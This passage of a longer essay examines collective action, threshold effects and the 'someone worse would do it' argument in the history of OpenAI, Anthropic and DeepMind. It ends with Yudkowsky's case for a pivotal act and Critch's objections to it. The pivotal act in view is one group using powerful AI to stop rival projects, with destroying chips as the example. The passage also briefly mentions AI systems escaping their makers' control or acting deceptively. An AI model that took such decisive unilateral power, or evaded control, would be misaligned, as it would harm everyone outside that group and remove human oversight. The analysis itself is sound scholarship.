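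Brian Berkey (2019), in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, replied that Dietz had misread the other critics, who wanted to change what effective altruists say individuals should do. Berkey had earlier argued that those critics face a dilemma. Effective altruists can already recommend working for a reform if your work would help bring it about, but if it wouldn't, because too few others will join, it seems unreasonable to ask you to neglect people you could help. In the 2019 paper, Berkey adds that views like Regan's already require people to be ready to cooperate and pool their resources, so the movement doesn't have to decide whether groups have obligations of their own.

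Berkey's reply answers the charge against effective altruism's principles but concedes much of the critics' practical point. A researcher choosing between a company job and a standards committee doesn't need to settle the nature of group obligations, as long as they ask who else would join and what they could do together. Even this willingness to cooperate may have limits. In *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, edited by Campbell and Torpman (2024), Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen argue that appeals to a cooperative attitude can change the problem. If my attitude influences you, your choice isn't fixed, whereas in Regan's case it is. And if adopting the attitude has realistic downsides, it may not be required.

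### When benefits arrive all at once

Broi (2019), in *Effective altruism and systemic change*, doubted that Dietz's objection was as damaging as it seemed, and suggested that critics look at effective altruists' methods instead of their principles. Broi particularly questioned the assumptions that returns diminish, as with doctors in Britain, and that neglected problems have easy gains left. These assumptions fit a disease that nobody is treating, but they can mislead when a project needs many participants. If hardly anyone supports a safety standard, the next supporter may achieve less than the twentieth would.

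In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (2022), Nicolas Côté and Bastian Steuwer make a similar point about measurement. They describe a method they call "myopic marginalism", in which an evaluator divides a charity's past benefits by its costs, or compares the latest change in each, and assumes that the next dollar will achieve about as much as the last. This works for bed nets, because the benefits rise smoothly with the number of nets. It fails when benefits are lumpy, meaning they arrive all at once when an effort reaches some threshold. Suppose a farmer's field is full of rocks that each take two people to lift. The first worker lifts nothing, so a farmer using this method would conclude that a second would lift nothing either, and would never clear the field.

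Social customs can have thresholds too. Footbinding lasted for a thousand years in China because each family had reason to follow the custom as long as the others did. It ended within a generation once a large enough minority stopped. Before that point, people who gave up the custom suffered for it and gained little, so an evaluator who looked only at results would have called the campaign against footbinding a waste of money.

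We can therefore learn little from a low score, because such an evaluator would give a campaign the same score whether it was about to succeed or was hopeless. Côté and Steuwer don't think Shapley values or group obligations solve this problem, since a group that doesn't know where the threshold is can't tell whether its joint plan will reach it. The problem is much easier when the threshold is known. For example, if a water treatment plant has a fixed building cost, donors can work out whether they have enough money. For less predictable projects, Côté and Steuwer suggest looking for well-run, transparent organisations that meet their own goals. They conclude that donors may reasonably support either a measurable programme or an important project with lumpy benefits.

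Safety standards and treaties may achieve little until enough parties join, so a poor record so far is weak evidence against joining. Bids for control have thresholds too. A faction may have little influence over a company's decisions with 49% of the votes but control all of them with 51%. An evaluator who extrapolated from past results would undervalue the faction's campaign just as badly as a campaign for a safety standard. Marginalism therefore favours power only if planners apply it to cooperative work but not to bids for control. Planners drawn to stories of decisive action might do this.

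### A small chance of tipping the result

In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Julia Nefsky (2023) tries to explain how someone can contribute when no single contribution seems to matter. She uses a version of an example from Parfit in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water and ten thousand thirsty men are in the desert. A cart will carry the water to the men, who will share it equally. Your pint gives each man one ten-thousandth of a pint, which seems too little for him to feel. Nefsky argues that an act can still help by making progress toward a result, even if it doesn't change which result occurs.

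On this view, taking part isn't enough. Nefsky imagines two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. One passer-by has $10, another has $5 and a third has a quarter. The first two can buy three bars between them. If the third adds the quarter, the money still buys only three bars, so the third person has joined in but helped nobody. Similarly, you have little or no reason to pour your pint into the cart if a machine is certain to fill it anyway. Your contribution matters only while the result still depends on what people do, so signing a petition for a law that has already passed helps nobody.

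Parfit gave a simpler reason to pour the water. If no single pint relieved anyone's thirst at all, all the pints together couldn't either, so each must do some good, even if it is too little to notice. A pint shared among thousands of men does about as much good as a pint given to one. Nefsky's account doesn't require the claim that people can feel better without noticing. But a planner choosing between two projects also needs to know how much each contribution helps, which the idea of making progress doesn't measure.

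When success depends on reaching a threshold, we can estimate one person's expected contribution by multiplying the value of success by the chance that they tip the result. Parfit used this method to defend voting. Suppose one vote has a one-in-100-million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and the better candidate would benefit 200 million Americans. The expected benefit of the vote is then twice the average benefit to each of them, and voting is worthwhile if this exceeds what the voter gives up to vote.

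For an example with fewer people, suppose that ten companies are deciding whether to adopt a safety standard, which is worth 100 units if at least six adopt it and nothing otherwise. You decide for one company, and adopting the standard would use up staff time that could produce 3 units elsewhere. Your choice tips the result only if exactly five of the other nine adopt the standard. If each of them does so independently with probability p, the chance of this is:

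126 × p⁵ × (1 − p)⁴

where 126 is the number of ways to pick five companies out of nine.

| Chance that each other company adopts | Chance of success without you | Chance of success with you | Expected value of adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 25.4% | 50.0% | 24.6 |
| 80% | 91.4% | 98.0% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 0.7 |

Adopting the standard is the better use of staff only in the two middle rows. At 20%, too few companies are likely to join, and at 90%, the standard will almost certainly succeed without you. In the second row, adopting is worth eight times as much as the alternative, even though your decision probably won't change the result. An evaluator who looked only at what the first five adopters had achieved would score adopting at zero.

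The figure of 24.6 depends heavily on the companies' decisions being independent. Suppose instead that the political mood is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each company has a 90% chance of adopting if it is good and a 10% chance if it is bad. Each company's overall chance is still 50%, but now nearly all of them will adopt or hardly any will. The chance that exactly five of the other nine adopt falls to about 0.4%, and the value of your decision falls from 24.6 units to 0.4. Companies that watch the same rivals and governments may well move together, so a planner who assumes independence could greatly overestimate the value of joining.

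The same method works for an unknown threshold, if we are willing to guess. Suppose the standard could need any number of adopters from one to ten, all equally likely, and five companies have already adopted it without success. If nobody else will join after you, your company has a one-in-five chance of completing the group, so adopting is worth 20 units. Côté and Steuwer would object that we have little basis for assuming that all the thresholds are equally likely. But they accept that even unreliable estimates may reliably favour some programmes over others. Any reasonable guess is better than treating the next step as worthless because the earlier ones achieved nothing.

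### Can a coalition seek power too?

A company that adopts the standard gains no control over the other nine, but its decision can still be very valuable. Counterfactual reasoning can therefore support joining others, as long as the planner estimates the chance of changing the outcome instead of assuming it is zero. The collective accounts also support joining, because under them planners should consider what a willing group could do before settling for what they can do alone.

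But none of these views is about power, and they would support a coalition that wanted it. Suppose the ten participants are board members, and six votes would hand an AI project to a single founder who they believe would use it well. If they value success at 100 units, every figure in the table stays the same. Harm to people outside the boardroom should reduce that value, but board members who trust the founder may not see any harm. Regan's two steps don't remove the danger either. People who disagree about what would be best may not count as willing cooperators, and the group then treats their behaviour as fixed and plans around it. A coalition could treat outsiders much as Hoffman's Bob treats Alice.

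Needing many participants provides some protection. Six board members have to agree, and any of them can back out, whereas a founder who already has control can act alone. A broad coalition is also more likely to include someone who objects. However, this mainly protects the coalition's own members. If the six largest AI companies wrote a standard that only large companies could afford to meet, they would share power among themselves and keep smaller rivals out.

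These accounts also favour gaining influence through persuasion. Parfit argued that someone who could persuade a group to do better together ought to do so, even if their own act was already the best available to them alone. Suppose you could raise each of the other companies' chances of adopting from 20% to 50% in the ten-company example. With your own company on board, the chance of success would rise from 2% to 50%, a gain of 48 units, whereas adopting the standard without persuading anyone was worth only 1.7. Someone whom all the companies trust is therefore extremely valuable. They also have some power, since they may decide who gets invited and what the group discusses, but their influence lasts only while the others choose to listen.

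Control becomes more attractive when planners doubt that others will join them. Whiff shouldn't push if the chance that Poof will push is below 37.5%. Similarly, a planner who distrusts every possible partner will look for a plan that seems to need nobody's agreement. A bid for control can look like that, although it usually needs funders, staff and the defeat of rivals. Even the best joint plan is a poor choice for someone who would carry it out alone, but that is a separate question from whether a group of AI developers could prevent a catastrophe without one of them in charge.

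People can reduce this risk by making conditional promises. Parfit considered agreements in which each person promises to act only if everyone else makes the same promise. If Whiff and Poof could make such promises and trusted each other, the result would be 10 if both promised and 6 if either refused. Neither would risk getting 0, so neither would need to be confident about the other beforehand. Parfit thought large groups would rarely get everyone to agree, but the ten companies don't need everyone. Each could promise to adopt the standard once five others had made the same promise, and if too few signed, no company would have wasted its staff's time. The companies would still have to trust one another to keep the promise, or be able to check.

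## Has "someone worse would do it" led safety advocates to build powerful AI?

A conditional promise is worth making only if the others might keep it. Several founders of today's leading AI companies began by believing that the others would not. They reasoned that nobody could stop the technology, so a careful group should build it first. Philosophers had debated this kind of reasoning long before, starting with the case of a man whose reluctance to do a job would make him useful in it.

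### The reluctant chemist

Bernard Williams's *Against Utilitarianism* (1973) describes George, a chemist with small children who badly needs work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who is likely to pursue the research with more zeal. By counterfactual reasoning, George should accept, because the weapons would be developed more slowly and his family would be better off. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate one of his deepest commitments.

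William MacAskill applied this reasoning to career advice in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). In his example, Sophie can work for a charity, or earn far more elsewhere and donate most of it. If she turned down the charity job, someone nearly as good would do it. But few people who might take the lucrative job in her place would donate the money, so she adds nearly the full value of her donations. MacAskill then extended the argument to "morally controversial" careers, such as engineering for a petrochemical company. Someone will do that job whether or not Sophie does, so taking it need not increase emissions. He argued that the people most at risk from climate change would ask her to take it if they understood this.

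The argument requires that Sophie do no more harm than the person she displaces. If she would do as much harm or more, MacAskill required a much larger benefit in return. His real-life example was Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. George and Schindler both do good partly by getting less done than someone else would in their posts.

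MacAskill didn't extend the argument to "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a 2015 reply, objected that replaceability alone doesn't rule such careers out. Drug dealers can also tell themselves that someone worse would take their place, and the drug lord Pablo Escobar built schools and health centres. The reply added that a banker can easily count the lives a donation saves but can hardly estimate one person's share of the blame for a financial crisis, and that shared blame feels lighter. A planner tends to leave the same scattered harms out of plan C.

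A reader of that reply noticed that the baseline also depends on what the displaced person does next. A hitman who loses a contract to an altruist will look for another contract rather than go to work for a charity. Likewise, an engineer who loses a post at one AI company to a safety advocate will probably find one at another, so the industry gains a worker.

MacAskill's own organisation, 80,000 Hours, soon gave the argument less weight. In 2015 it said that people commonly misused the argument by dismissing either the harm or the good a job would do because someone else would otherwise take it. If half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still a large harm. 80,000 Hours added that harmful work can damage a person's character and reputation and encourage others to do the same. It apologised for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version of the argument,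 including as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It also worried that the idea had put some people off joining valuable organisations, so the misuse didn't always push people toward power or money.

### Founding a company is different from filling a job

In May of the same year, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In a fuller copy of the email, in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he also suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and staff would receive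 start-up-like pay.

The replacement argument was therefore present from the start, before OpenAI had a product to defend, though so was the idea of generous pay. Musk's version was more personal. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him saying in 2016 that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. Greg Brockman, another founder, gave a different reason in a message quoted in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*. He hoped to enter the field as a neutral group that would collaborate widely and turn the conversation toward humanity winning. The founders also planned a safeguard. A November 2015 email, which OpenAI later published, proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

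These emails became public through a lawsuit between Musk and Altman and through OpenAI's posts about the dispute, so both sides had reasons to release the ones that helped them. They are good evidence of what the founders told one another but weaker evidence of their motives.

Altman's argument resembles George's but lacks the two features that made George's case persuasive. The post George takes would exist without him, but OpenAI's founders added a second laboratory and left Google's in place. George also helps by working slowly, which a laboratory trying to build powerful AI first cannot do.

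Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google working alone would build advanced AI with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that a more careful laboratory would cut the risk to 10%. Competition makes both of them hurry, which adds 8 points to the risk whoever wins. If each has an even chance of winning, the overall risk is the average of 28% and 18%, or 23%, so founding the more careful laboratory has increased the danger. The new laboratory would have to win more than 80% of the time to bring the risk below 20%. If the hurry added only 4 points, it would have to win more than 40% of the time. Whether founding the laboratory reduces the risk therefore depends heavily on how much it speeds up the race, which Altman's email does not mention.

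The founders soon came to fear one another. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes a 2017 email in which Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Musk had feared that DeepMind's chief executive would become a dictator, and now his co-founders feared the same of him. Musk tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company. In an email quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), he called Tesla the only path that could hope to compete with Google, though he thought its chances were small. He left OpenAI in 2018 and later founded another AI company, xAI.

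Dario Amodei and several colleagues also left OpenAI, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Anthropic makes the replacement argument openly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It calls its strategy a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others. The worry about Google has thus contributed to the creation of at least three competitors. By late 2026, the strongest publicly available models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

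### How safety research fed into ChatGPT

Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), which covers OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, makes the fullest case that safety advocates sped up AI. Ngo, a safety advocate who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, argues that researchers who wanted to make AI safe did much of the work that made it powerful. He calls their outlook "pragmatic alignment", in which people accepted almost any argument about good consequences as a reason to build AI and almost never said publicly that someone was misusing such arguments.

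Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Around 2018, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had a proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and they regarded RLHF as a first step. The work began with simple behaviours in toy environments and led to InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. He thinks a far-sighted person who wanted only to make AI more capable would have done much the same engineering.

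Amodei pushed OpenAI to build larger models, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed a model good enough to discuss human values with. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this inside the company and Irving supported it. In 2021 a team began work on WebGPT, which could browse the internet. The safety argument was that a model that could look things up would be more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought many billions of dollars into the field.

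Someone who had worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI replied to Ngo that he had told everyone involved at the time that the honesty argument was obviously poor. If he remembers correctly, the argument's weakness could be seen without hindsight.

DeepMind's history is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the race was already under way. In 2018 and 2019 its leaders expected progress to come from agents in virtual worlds, and they paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models. Then Irving moved there from OpenAI. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, Irving's message to his new colleagues was that they had better up their game, and that a race had begun without DeepMind realising it. Irving helped to start DeepMind's first large language model in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's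 chief executive, later said he had expected the method to fail.

In its first paper, Anthropic set out to train an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". Ngo complains that no such general assistant existed to be made safe, so the researchers built one to have something to work on. Making a model more helpful is also hard to tell apart from making it more capable. A researcher commenting on Ngo's post cited *Safetywashing*, a study in which about half of the safety benchmarks tested were highly correlated with general capability. This correlation doesn't make the safety work worthless, but a better score may reflect little more than a stronger model.

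### Who was the someone else?

Ngo traces these choices to flattering counterfactuals. People who ask what would have happened without their work can imagine many answers, and pay, prestige or a strong wish to matter can lead them to favor those in which the work was needed. Tetlock's liberals and conservatives also favored flattering counterfactuals about the end of the Cold War. Ngo thinks this reasoning was especially common inside AI companies, and that most people deceived themselves as well as others. He includes himself, since prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and he once voted down a post critical of the company because he was afraid of alienating it.

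His example of the replacement argument at its worst is the release of ChatGPT. He expects the team reasoned that someone else would release such a system if they didn't. But safety advocates were deeply involved in the two most likely alternatives, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude, and were justifying their own work the same way. Each group could be right that the others would go ahead, as Parfit's two gunmen were about each other, and the excuse would still fail for all of them together.

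Suppose three laboratories are each about to release a chatbot, and any one of them would delay the first release by a month if it held back alone. Each decides that a month's delay isn't worth holding back for. If no outsider could have produced such a system for two years, the three together have brought the first release forward by two years, although their separate estimates add up to three months. Each laboratory estimated its own effect correctly, but none considered their combined effect.

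The size of the joint effect depends on what outsiders would have done. One commenter asked Ngo whether "someone else will do it" wasn't simply a fact about the world. Another listed Google Brain, Facebook, Nvidia and many university researchers who would have carried on regardless. A third thought that safety advocates had brought AI forward by two to four years at most. Ngo partly agrees. The journalist Karen Hao argued in *Empire of AI* that only OpenAI could have produced the huge models of recent years, but Ngo disagrees because computing power was getting cheaper for everyone. Ngo and the commenters therefore both expect that somebody would eventually have built these systems, and they disagree about when.

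The evidence is also incomplete for the release of ChatGPT, the most important event in Ngo's account. Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time, but he says he doesn't clearly remember how, or whether, the ChatGPT team justified the release in terms of safety, so the replacement argument there is his reconstruction. The argument is much better documented in Altman's email and Anthropic's constitution.

### Speeding up now to go slower later

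Some advocates went further and argued that faster progress now would itself make the world safer. If developers hold back while computer hardware keeps improving, an "overhang" of unused capacity builds up. When someone uses it, AI may improve so fast that nobody has time to react. In a passage Ngo quotes, Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would hide what models could do, which would slow progress at first but lead to "faster and more abrupt change later".

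The argument is about how long AI stays at a dangerous level of capability, when safety researchers can study realistic systems and governments are likely to pay attention. Suppose AI would take four years to get past this level on today's hardware, but only one year on the hardware available four years from now.

| | Enters the danger zone | Leaves it | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push ahead now | Year 0 | Year 4 | 4 years |
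| Wait | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year |

Pushing ahead loses one year overall but gains three years in the period that matters most. Someone could reasonably accept that trade. But suppose early success attracts so much money that hardware improves quickly, and that period lasts only a year and a half. Pushing ahead then gains only six months in that period and loses three and a half years overall.

Ngo thinks something like this happened. He notes that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also objects to how freely people used the argument. They defended speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that some other bottleneck would limit overall progress. But if advocates find a reason to speed up every input, no bottleneck remains. Others in the field worked on getting visas for AI researchers or considered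 starting a European AI project.

Hardware was the last one left, and many safety researchers now think that AI could improve itself rapidly through better software alone. Ngo thinks this defeats the argument. A commenter fairly objected that even software improvement would be slower with fewer chips. The same commenter conceded that impressive early models could attract more hardware investment, but hadn't worked out how much. Another thought that chip factories were already running at capacity, so extra money could do little for now. The overhang argument is therefore coherent, but it needs a forecast of how investors will respond, and the people who relied on it seldom gave one.

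### What the builders say in reply

In a published defence of his work on RLHF, Christiano says he thinks it mattered little to ChatGPT, which would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo replied that, in OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, pointed out that the small model had been trained on the preferences of similar raters, which probably inflated its score. Ngo at first said that this didn't change his point much, but later accepted that it could reduce the factor of 100 considerably. It remains uncertain how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT.

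The work also seemed more reasonable at the time. A commenter reminded Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic writers, had praised a follow-up paper in which researchers used human feedback to train models to summarise text. Yudkowsky liked that they had predicted the method would break down if pushed too hard, and had measured when it did. Ngo said this moved him a little toward seeing the research as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

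Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, partly defended OpenAI in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022). He agreed that most of its researchers worked on making models more capable, and he thought the company should do more on alignment. But he denied that its leaders dismissed the risk of extinction or were unaware of the danger of a race. OpenAI's 2018 charter had promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Hilton thought disagreements about the company's strategy were largely about facts, and said he was extremely uncertain.

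Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced AI, gave the most searching reply to Ngo. He pointed out that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so almost any progress on alignment will make the products sell better. Showing that safety research had commercial value therefore doesn't show that it did more harm than good. Ngo had also said little about the benefits. Today's models mostly don't cause havoc, they reason in words that people can monitor, and they are somewhat useful for tasks that can't be checked automatically. Marks thinks each of these could have turned out much worse, and that past safety work probably deserves some of the credit. He also considers RLHF the right first step, because a researcher who skips the simple method can't tell whether a complicated one adds anything.

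Marks also conceded some points. He now finds the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked", and he thinks it very unlikely that speeding up one's favourite AI company is the best way to improve the world. This comes close to rejecting the replacement argument as a reason to join Anthropic's other teams. He justifies working there by arguing that safety research on the company's models is useful whoever leads. Ngo compared such researchers to engineers who join an arms programme before the First World War to make its weapons more precise, and whose success attracts more money to the programme. Marks had already made a similar comparison, along with a more favourable one to battlefield medics.

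Another commenter defended staying on different grounds, arguing that there will always be people who build AI and that it is better if they fear what it might do. If everyone with that fear resigns, only people without it will be left. This is George's argument again, and it works best for someone who would slow the work down or make it safer from inside, and much less well for someone whose talent speeds the company up.

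### Two races that looked different afterwards

The replacement argument depends on knowing what the rival is doing. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield described two people who were wrong about this, one of whom was the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard helped persuade President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons in 1939 because he feared Germany would build them first. In 1942 the German authorities decided against a full-scale effort, just as the American one was becoming enormous. By the summer of 1945 Germany had surrendered without a bomb, and Szilard was petitioning the president to restrain the use of the weapon he had helped bring about.

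Daniel Ellsberg was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He worked on plans for nuclear war, believing that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had four, when the United States had about forty. Both men were intelligent, well informed and sincerely worried about catastrophe. Secrecy kept them from seeing what their rivals were doing, and the people around them shared their fear.

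AI companies can see more of each other because they release products and publish some of their research. OpenAI's founders were right that Google had a leading AI laboratory in DeepMind, but they were less able to judge what it would do if nobody challenged it. If Mallaby's account is correct, DeepMind wasn't racing to build language models until someone from OpenAI urged it to.

Belfield chose cases in which the fear of a rival was mistaken, so they can't show how often such fears are mistaken. People who predicted in 1945 that the Soviet Union would soon build an atomic bomb were proved right within four years. Belfield's cases do suggest that someone about to join a race could ask what evidence would show that the rival had slowed down or stopped, and whether they would hear of it in time. Most of Szilard's colleagues in the Manhattan Project kept working after they learned that Germany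 had no bomb.

### Where argument and self-interest part ways

Nearly everyone in these histories could cite a safety argument for what they did, but they could also expect money, status and fascinating work. One reader of Ngo's post recalled Amodei staying up late to write code early in his machine learning career and saying that he might be really good at it. The reader found this a more believable motive than anything about overhangs. Others pointed out that many people in AI safety had hoped since their youth for the cures and wealth that advanced AI might bring, and had never wanted to stop it. Any of these motives would lead talented people to join leading laboratories and build large models, so their doing so is poor evidence for any one of them.

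Better evidence comes from cases where the argument conflicted with self-interest, as it did for Altman. Around 2022 or 2023, he told Ngo that faster progress would prevent a build-up of unused computing power. Anyone who took this seriously should have been wary of making far more computing power available, but Ngo later heard that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. Altman had dropped the safety argument once it implied that he should hold back.

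Other cases point the other way. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out but held it back for fear of speeding up the race. If so, the company gave up what might have been the most valuable head start in the industry. Amodei has an interest in saying this, but Ngo also gives Anthropic credit for the decision. Ngo had accused Amodei of being unwilling to delay even a paper on how models improve with size, but withdrew the charge after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months. Christiano and Hilton left OpenAI for a small research group with far less money and prestige. Ngo responds that a few years at a leading company already bring most of the prestige available, so someone who leaves afterwards gives up less than it seems.

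Restraint is also easy to miss. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, told Ngo that in early 2023 the group had thought of several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write down their reasoning. The group published none of these ideas and went on with other research. It received almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. A history of AI will mostly cover people who built something, and will make the replacement argument look more influential than it was, because people who considered the argument and rejected it left little to write about.

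Ngo doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he says he can't reliably do the large-scale reasoning about consequences that this would require. He is more confident that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend shouldn't be trusted with great power. But to say that safety advocates made things worse, we also have to compare the present with a world in which they stayed away, which nobody has seen. In that world, people might have had several more years to prepare, or the same models might have arrived a little later, built by people who had never thought about the danger.

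The argument's own effect is easiest to see in people who would otherwise have had scruples, because an ambitious engineer with no worries about AI doesn't need the argument to justify building it. Several researchers who had joined OpenAI to work on alignment worked on WebGPT, and Ngo remembers the safety case for it as enough to bring them in. Money and curiosity alone might not have persuaded them.

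## Does preventing catastrophe require one actor with decisive power?

OpenAI's founders argued that a careful group should build powerful AI before a careless one did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks getting there first would not be enough, because one of the careless groups would soon catch up. On this view, the careful group has to stop the others, which takes much more power than running a good laboratory.

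### The case for a pivotal act

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If all the large developers held back, they would only delay the danger until smaller ones caught up. Removing it would require stopping all progress in both hardware and software worldwide.

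Building something weak and harmless wouldn't help the careful group either. Yudkowsky remarked that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't prevent another company from destroying the world six months later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first project is perfectly safe and five others follow, each with an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Extra care at the first project can't raise that figure, because the danger comes from the other five.

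Yudkowsky concluded that the first group must use its AI for a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is destroying the chips that AI runs on, which he says he doesn't advocate and mentions only to show how much power such an act would take. He also argued that no weak pivotal act exists. If a mild act could stop every other developer without advanced AI, people could carry it out today. They can't, because the developers they would need to stop are about as capable as they are. The group would therefore need an AI that can do things its makers can't work out for themselves. Such an AI could also kill everyone, so its makers would have to get it right on the first serious attempt.

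He admits that this is a bad position to be in. He would accept an AI that could do the job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That standard is reasonable only if extinction is otherwise almost certain, as he believes it is.

The argument shows that somebody must change what the other projects do, but it doesn't show that one project must stop them. In the example, stopping four of the five would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 33% to 80%. Cutting each project's risk from 20% to 2% would raise that chance to 90%, even with all five still running.

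### A definition that leaves out small contributions

*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* traces the term "pivotal act" to a 2015 entry on Arbital, a reference site, and credits Yudkowsky with the definition. The entry, *Pivotal act*, defines such acts as actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. They need not involve coercing or stopping anyone. One of the entry's examples is greatly enhancing human intelligence.

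The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up, where a red ace means things go well and a black ace means they go badly. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but wouldn't count as pivotal. Arbital keeps the definition strict because people are good at making easy work sound important. For example, someone who wants an AI safety grant to write about unemployed truck drivers can argue that unemployment slows growth, which makes countries more hostile, which makes an arms race harder to prevent. The entry warns that nearly any comfortable project will qualify once arguments can run through "big common pools of goodness".

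This warning is sensible for someone reading grant applications, but it can mislead someone ranking plans. Suppose a pivotal act would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 90%, but has only a 1% chance of working. Its expected gain is 0.4 percentage points, less than half the gain from the card that Arbital calls not pivotal. If the gains add up, twenty people who each added one point would add 20 points in total. Arbital concedes that nobody would need to sort plans this way if they could put solid numbers on each one. Without those numbers, the definition works much like the filter that hid two-thirds of plan I's benefits. One of the pools Arbital warns about is friendliness between nations, which any agreement on AI would need.

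### Harm from the intention alone

By 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch had heard the argument for forcibly stopping other projects from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he broke it into three steps. First, AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values. Second, if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI. Therefore, the first group should use its AGI to shut down the other projects.

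Critch accepted the first two steps, but wanted the second to be about what the world allows rather than what one group allows. He rejected the third because it assumes that the company must do everything itself. Well before it had AGI, a company would probably have other surprising systems it could show to influential outsiders who had doubted such things were possible. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

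He also thought the plan would do harm even if nobody carried it out. The group would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents. Other organisations would be reluctant to work with them, and new employees who expressed doubts would come under suspicion. Rival companies would hear about the plan from departing staff, fear for their property and even their safety, and race harder to get AGI first. If the group won the race, it would feel pressure to use its power before anyone could take it away. In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch added that a chief executive would also have reason to fear such employees, because someone willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might one day take the AI and use it against their own employer.

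Critch had no real case to test these predictions on, since he believed that none of the leading companies had such a plan. But OpenAI's founders came to fear one another when nobody was close to having AGI, which suggests that this kind of fear starts easily.

One reader of the second post doubted that the intention mattered. The reader argued that a group with a truly aligned AGI would ask it what to do, and the AGI would talk the group out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. Rivals could foresee this, so the group's original attitude wouldn't affect the race. But rivals would have to trust the group's AGI years before it existed, and if they trusted each other that much, they would have little reason to race.

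Critch thought humanity should develop ways to shut down AI systems in an emergency, such as when one escapes its makers' control, but that AI companies should not plan to do it themselves. A company in that role would be judging the safety of its competitors. On Critch's account, it would also add to the danger by using a new and possibly deceptive AI to make a drastic change in the world.

### Spreading the work over many institutions

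In the second post, Critch offered an alternative. He used "pivotal outcome" to mean a change large enough to put humanity on a safer path, and pointed out that many institutions could bring one about together. For example, the internet might become far more secure and gain some means of shutting down computers that run rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but what Critch called a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part of it. He agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, but took this as a reason for nobody to attempt a pivotal act. He thought a process would be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and easier because it wouldn't keep alarming people, though he didn't predict that it would succeed.

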